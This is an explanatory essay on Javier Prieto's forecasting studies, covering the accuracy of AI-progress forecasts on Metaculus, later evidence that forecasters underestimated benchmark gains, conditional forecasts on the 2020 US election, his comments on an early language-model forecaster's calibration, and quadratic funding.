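Longer-range forecasts did not score measurably worse. Prieto fitted a straight line to the scores and horizons, and the 95% interval for its slope ran from −0.002 to 0.002. He probably measured the horizon in days, in which case the interval includes a fall of about 0.7 points for each extra year, which is as large as the average score. The data were therefore too noisy to show whether a longer horizon hurts accuracy, and the objection about early closing remains unresolved.

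The scores were also unrelated to the number of forecasters on a question. This is mildly surprising, since combining forecasts usually helps. But each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and Prieto thought most of the benefit comes from the first 30 or so.

He also looked at an earlier series of AI questions that Metaculus ran in late 2019 and early 2020 on a separate part of its site. A mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered them. Their average score on the 11 resolved questions with numerical answers was 1.766, or about 3.4 times the uniform density. Their forecasts showed no evidence of bias. They may have been better forecasters or had easier questions, but 11 questions are too few to tell.

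### Have forecasters kept underestimating benchmarks?

Other forecasts from the same years were wrong in the same direction. In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt held a forecasting contest that included MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the true results on such benchmarks fell far into the upper tail of the forecasts. In Steinhardt's contests, which ran until 2023, the Metaculus crowd was among the best calibrated and Hypermind's forecasters were the furthest off. If the same was true in Open Philanthropy's tournament, including Hypermind would have increased the bias Prieto found.

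The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provides stronger evidence. It had 169 participants, either superforecasters or experts in one of the subjects, and by 2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

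| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasters overestimated progress in carbon removal, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

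The tournament confirms that people underestimated AI progress on benchmarks in the period Prieto studied. It cannot show whether they later learned from this, because they made their forecasts in 2022, before ChatGPT.

A survey about 2025 suggests that some did. At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest began asking people to predict the best scores a year later, and 421 took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

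| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

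Survey respondents' forecasts were much too low on Cybench, somewhat too low on OSWorld, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and almost exactly right on the other two benchmarks. They had some help, because OpenAI announced its o3 model early in the survey, which raised the best FrontierMath score to 24%. The respondents were also an unusual group, since most came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

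More typical forecasters kept underestimating benchmarks. In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel that August, predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's readers had predicted the 2025 figure correctly months before the panel began.

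Todd found the same pattern in most of the forecasts he checked. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts were somewhat closer. Progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

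He gave two reasons for his early mistakes. Progress sped up in 2024, but he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also extended scores in a straight line, although a rise from 2% to 4% is more like a later rise from 10% to 20% than one from 10% to 12%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

The panel as a whole was still too cautious in spring 2026. One question was about the length of software task that an AI system can complete with 80% success, which the research organisation METR measures in hours of an expert's time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters expected 3.5. METR published a result of 3.1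 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

Even people who expected fast progress sometimes underestimated it. In August 2026, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* checked a set of predictions made that January and estimated that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. Progress was at first slower than in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that Eli Lifland co-wrote. Todd put the actual pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. But in November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

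Prieto was right not to assume that progress would slow, but only partly right that forecasters would learn. These later studies cover other groups of forecasters, so they do not show whether the Metaculus prediction is still too low.

The other half of his 2023 view, that AI's practical effects would lag behind its test scores, has been less accurate. Readers surveyed by AI Digest expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to earn a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. In the same survey, *Planned Obsolescence* was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Superforecasters then expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

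Prieto's economic questions were about stock market values rather than AI revenue, and the two can diverge. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* notes that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario while its valuation was behind. Public attention also grew more slowly than forecasters expected, consistent with Prieto's findings. AI Digest's readers predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

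## Conditional election forecasts and comments on AI forecasters

An account named "Javier" on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, posted two more pieces on forecasting. The first is a June 2023 note, *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts*, which he wrote as part of his job at Open Philanthropy but which gives only his own views. The second is a March 2024 comment on a paper about AI forecasters. The account gives no surname, but Prieto very probably wrote both, since he had published Open Philanthropy's study of its own predictions a year before the note.

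### Five indicators under two possible presidents

A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if some other event occurs. When the research organisation Ought put pairs of conditional questions on Metaculus, amanda@ought pointed out in *Possible Worlds Series* that every decision involves such a forecast, at least implicitly. A grantmaker, for instance, has to compare what it expects to happen with and without the grant.

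In early 2020, Open Philanthropy commissioned conditional forecasts from Hypermind on five US indicators: COVID-19 deaths, GDP, the S&P 500, the share of prime-age adults in work, and the country's rank in the World Happiness Report. Forecasters predicted each indicator for the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, once assuming Donald Trump would win the 2020 election and once assuming he would not. They submitted forecasts between August and November 2020. Prieto evaluated Hypermind's main combined forecast from the last day.

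Trump lost, so only the second set of forecasts could be scored. The table shows their results for 2022 on the two measures from Prieto's study of AI forecasts. A log score of 0 matches a uniform forecast, and a position of 0.5 is the middle of the distribution. The last two columns give the difference between the average forecasts with and without a Trump win, as a share of the range of answers Hypermind allowed.

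| Indicator | Log score, 2022 | Position of true value | Gap, 2022 | Gap, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths | minus infinity | 1.000 | 8.8% | 14.4% |
| Happiness rank | −1.054 | 0.052 | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Prime-age employment | −2.380 | 0.995 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| S&P 500 | 2.881 | 0.418 | 7.5% | 5.4% |
| GDP | 1.440 | 0.933 | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For 2024 the note gives only the gaps and not the forecasts themselves, so readers cannot use it to check them against what happened.

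The S&P 500 forecast gave the true value about seven times the probability density that a uniform forecast would have, and the GDP forecast nearly three times. The other three did worse than a uniform forecast. Four of the five true values fell outside the middle 80% of their forecast distributions. If the forecasts were well calibrated, only one would on average. Even allowing for the pandemic, which affected several of these indicators at once, the distributions were probably too narrow.

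The forecasters' worst miss was on COVID-19 deaths. They expected 100,000 to 300,000, and the note gives the true figure as 750,000. That figure may count only deaths after 2020, since the official US total had passed a million by the end of 2022. Prieto pointed out that Metaculus forecasts from the time had also largely missed the later waves of infection.

The log score was minus infinity because the forecast gave the true value no probability, but the question's allowed range may be part of the reason. The gap between the two forecasts was 8.8% of that range, and the error was about 13 times the gap. If both figures use the same scale, the error was larger than the whole range, so the true value must have been outside it, and no forecaster could have given it any probability.

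The employment forecast was about four percentage points too low. Forecasters expected the US to rank between 17th and 20th in happiness, but it ranked 15th. Prieto suggested that a question about average happiness might have worked better, because a country's rank also depends on how happy other countries are.

He guessed that GDP and the S&P 500 were easier because forecasters could extend a trend or copy the market's expectations from derivative prices. He looked for the mid-2020 price of S&P 500 futures expiring in December 2022, but found prices only from mid-2021 onwards. He suspected that hardly anyone trades these contracts until about 18 months before they expire. If so, forecasters in 2020 had no such price to copy, and it is more likely that they extended a trend.

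### What a gap between two forecasts means

The election outcome made little difference to most forecasts. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts* reports that only one of the ten gaps between conditional forecasts was larger than 10% of the range, and six were smaller than 5%. Forecasters were also about equally uncertain under either outcome.

The note is inconsistent about the direction of some gaps. According to its text, forecasters expected worse outcomes under Trump, with small exceptions such as slightly better employment and GDP in 2022. But the note defines each gap as the Trump forecast minus the other one, which would make the S&P 500 higher under Trump and 2022 employment and GDP slightly lower. The forecasts for COVID-19 deaths and the happiness rank were worse under Trump on either reading.

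Prieto asked what use conditional forecasts are if even a change of president barely moves them. He answered that these questions were a poor test, because outcomes such as economic growth may not depend much on who is president. Other conditional questions had produced large differences. For example, Metaculus users gave a 37% chance that the US would restrict computing capacity before 2050 if human-level AI arrived by 2040, but only 22% if it did not.

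He also considered the objection that anyone who expected a slide into autocracy or a violent insurrection under one president but not the other should have given very different forecasts even on these questions. He replied that forecasters had thought such disasters unlikely, citing Metaculus, where throughout 2020 the forecast chance of a second American civil war by July 2021 was about 0.5%. He acknowledged that a civil war is a much higher bar than an insurrection.

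Even a large gap would not have measured the effect of the election. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a vaccine before the vote, and that a vaccine would cut deaths from 300,000 to 100,000 whoever wins and raise Trump's chance of winning from 40% to 60%. A Trump victory would then be evidence that the vaccine came before the vote. The correct forecast would be 180,000 deaths if he wins and 220,000 if he loses, even though the president has no effect on deaths.

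*Forecasting the way I think about it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody can score a forecast of what would happen if only the president changed, because a world in which only one thing changes never comes about. Ordinary conditional forecasts can be scored when their condition is met. Over many pairs of questions, those scores would show whether conditional forecasts are generally well calibrated, but not whether the difference between the two forecasts in a particular pair was right.

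Prieto recommended a rule of thumb that a gap smaller than the method's usual error is more likely to be noise. Both of the gaps he considered meaningful fail this test. The error was about 13 times the gap for COVID-19 deaths and about twice the gap for the happiness rank.

The rule is too strict when both forecasts are wrong for the same reason. New variants would have raised deaths under either president, so both forecasts could be hundreds of thousands too low while the difference between them was about right. But only one of the two cases ever happens, so it is hard to know how much of the error the forecasts share, and Prieto's caution is a reasonable default.

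### Was an early AI forecaster too cautious?

In March 2024, Prieto commented on *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which described one of the first AI systems to come close to human forecasters. The system used GPT-3.5 to select and summarise relevant news articles, then combined six forecasts for each question from two versions of GPT-4. On 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms, its Brier score was 0.179, against 0.149 for the platforms' human crowds. GPT-4 without the news scored 0.208.

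Prieto thought the system looked underconfident below 10% and above 90%, meaning that those forecasts should have been closer to 0% or 100%. He was not sure, because the calibration charts had no confidence intervals. But the system also compared best with the crowd when the crowd was unsure and when a question had just opened, which is when extreme forecasts are least often justified.

He suspected that part of the cause was how the system combined its six forecasts. It used a "trimmed mean", which in this paper meant an average that halves the weight of the forecast furthest from the median. Averages tend to be underconfident when forecasters know different things. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Together the two pieces justify odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, but the average is still 80%.

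The usual remedy, which *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) describes, is extremizing: moving the combined forecast towards whichever of 0% and 100% is nearer. One method raises the odds to a power greater than 1:

New odds = (old odds)^√3

Raising the odds to this power turns a 90% forecast, or 9 to 1, into odds of about 45 to 1, or 98%. A 50% forecast stays the same. If events forecast at 90% happen 95% of the time, the adjustment improves their average Brier score from 0.050 to 0.048, but if they happen 90% of the time, it worsens the score from 0.090 to 0.096.

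Prieto was probably right about the problem but less so about its cause. The six forecasts came from two versions of the same model reading the same articles, so they contained little independent evidence to combine. On the questions used to tune the system, the plain mean, the median and the trimmed mean all scored between 0.165 and 0.166, and the individual forecasts averaged 0.168. Halawi and colleagues suggested instead that safety training had taught the model to hedge. They also reported that standard recalibration methods had not improved the system's performance, so extremizing may not have helped much either.

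Fred Zhang, one of the paper's authors, replied that they had not tried extremizing explicitly. He said that averaging the system's forecasts with the crowd's had much the same effect on forecasts below 10%, and that the average had a Brier score of 0.146, better than either alone. But the average also uses the crowd's knowledge and gives the crowd four times the system's weight, so it doesn't test Prieto's suggestion.

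Later tests of extremizing have had mixed results. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found that language models often hedge, such as by saying 60% when 85% would be right, and that simple extremizing is often enough for large gains. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the power of √3 to another set of AI forecasts, which slightly worsened their Brier score from 0.152 to 0.154. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Jose (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, had already shown theoretically that the best way of combining forecasts does not always make them more extreme. It seems safest to check a system's past forecasts for hedging before correcting for it.

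### Scoring forecasts over time

Prieto also thought the comparison with humans might understate the system's performance. The system forecast each question on up to five dates, and its score was a simple average over them, whereas Metaculus and INFER, another of the five platforms, weight each forecast by how long it stands. The dates were close together at first and then further apart. For a question open for 70 days, they fell on about days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. Prieto thought a simple average gave too little weight to the final forecast, which should be the best.

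Zhang said the authors had not known about the platforms' method, and agreed that more weight on later dates should narrow the gap with humans. The paper's results suggest it would widen the gap. The system trailed the crowd by 0.024 on the first three dates and by 0.030 over all five, so it must have trailed by more on the last two. More weight on later forecasts would improve the system's score, but the crowd's would improve more.

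Prieto also asked whether the authors had tried other dates. They had not, and Zhang explained that spacing the dates evenly between a question's opening and its resolution would give away information. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve early only if it happens, so the dates would hint at the answer.

A table gave the system's average score as 0.179, but a chart showed it below about 0.161 on every date. The scores differed because, as Zhang pointed out, the chart covered the questions used to tune the system and the table covered the final test questions.

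Prieto finished by asking whether humans would still win under a log score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Zhang promised to add log scores to the paper. Prieto also asked about the margins of error, which the paper had calculated as if all forecasts were independent, although forecasts of the same question on different dates are clearly related. Zhang referred him to standard methods for data collected over time, but did not know which would suit human-style forecasting and thought the problem was probably still open.

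AI forecasters have improved so much since then that the 2024 results are mainly of historical interest. Metaculus regularly compares a team of its ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, which means they typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a score of −0.26, far too small a difference to show that the professionals were better, though four of them still beat every individual bot. On ForecastBench, a separate test, the best models are about level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's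 *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

### Crowd size and ways to distribute money

On the Effective Altruism Forum, where he answered comments on his two accuracy studies, Prieto also argued that the real choice when paying for forecasts is between five excellent forecasters who charge $200 an hour and 200 anonymous ones who will work "for peanuts". The two groups would cost the same if the anonymous forecasters were paid $5 an hour. He was very unsure which group was better value and had never seen good data on it.

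The evidence since then is mixed. Halawi and colleagues cite a Metaculus analysis in which the combined forecast of all users consistently beat those of the best 5 to 30 users. Wilson found the reverse among bots in summer 2026, when a team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the professionals, much worse than the ten best bots. Neither comparison holds the budget fixed, so Prieto's question remains open.

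Prieto also commented on quadratic funding, a way for a donor to add to other people's contributions. Each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, so 100 people who give $1 each secure $10,000, while one person who gives $100 secures $100. A forum author had reported largely negative results for cases where contributors lack full information, and Prieto thought these results deserved to be better known. He considered quadratic voting, in which the cost of votes rises with the square of their number, a much stronger option.

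The author had assumed that experts who advise a grantmaker would not contribute their own money. Prieto proposed giving each expert money to keep or spend on projects, with quadratic matching for whatever they spent. This would make each contribution cost the expert something, but it would also pay experts who funded nothing.

He had been thinking about regranting, in which a funder gives other people money to distribute, for about a year and had not decided whether Open Philanthropy should use such mechanisms. He suggested studying the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant allocation method immediately and evaluating the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme once enough results were in.
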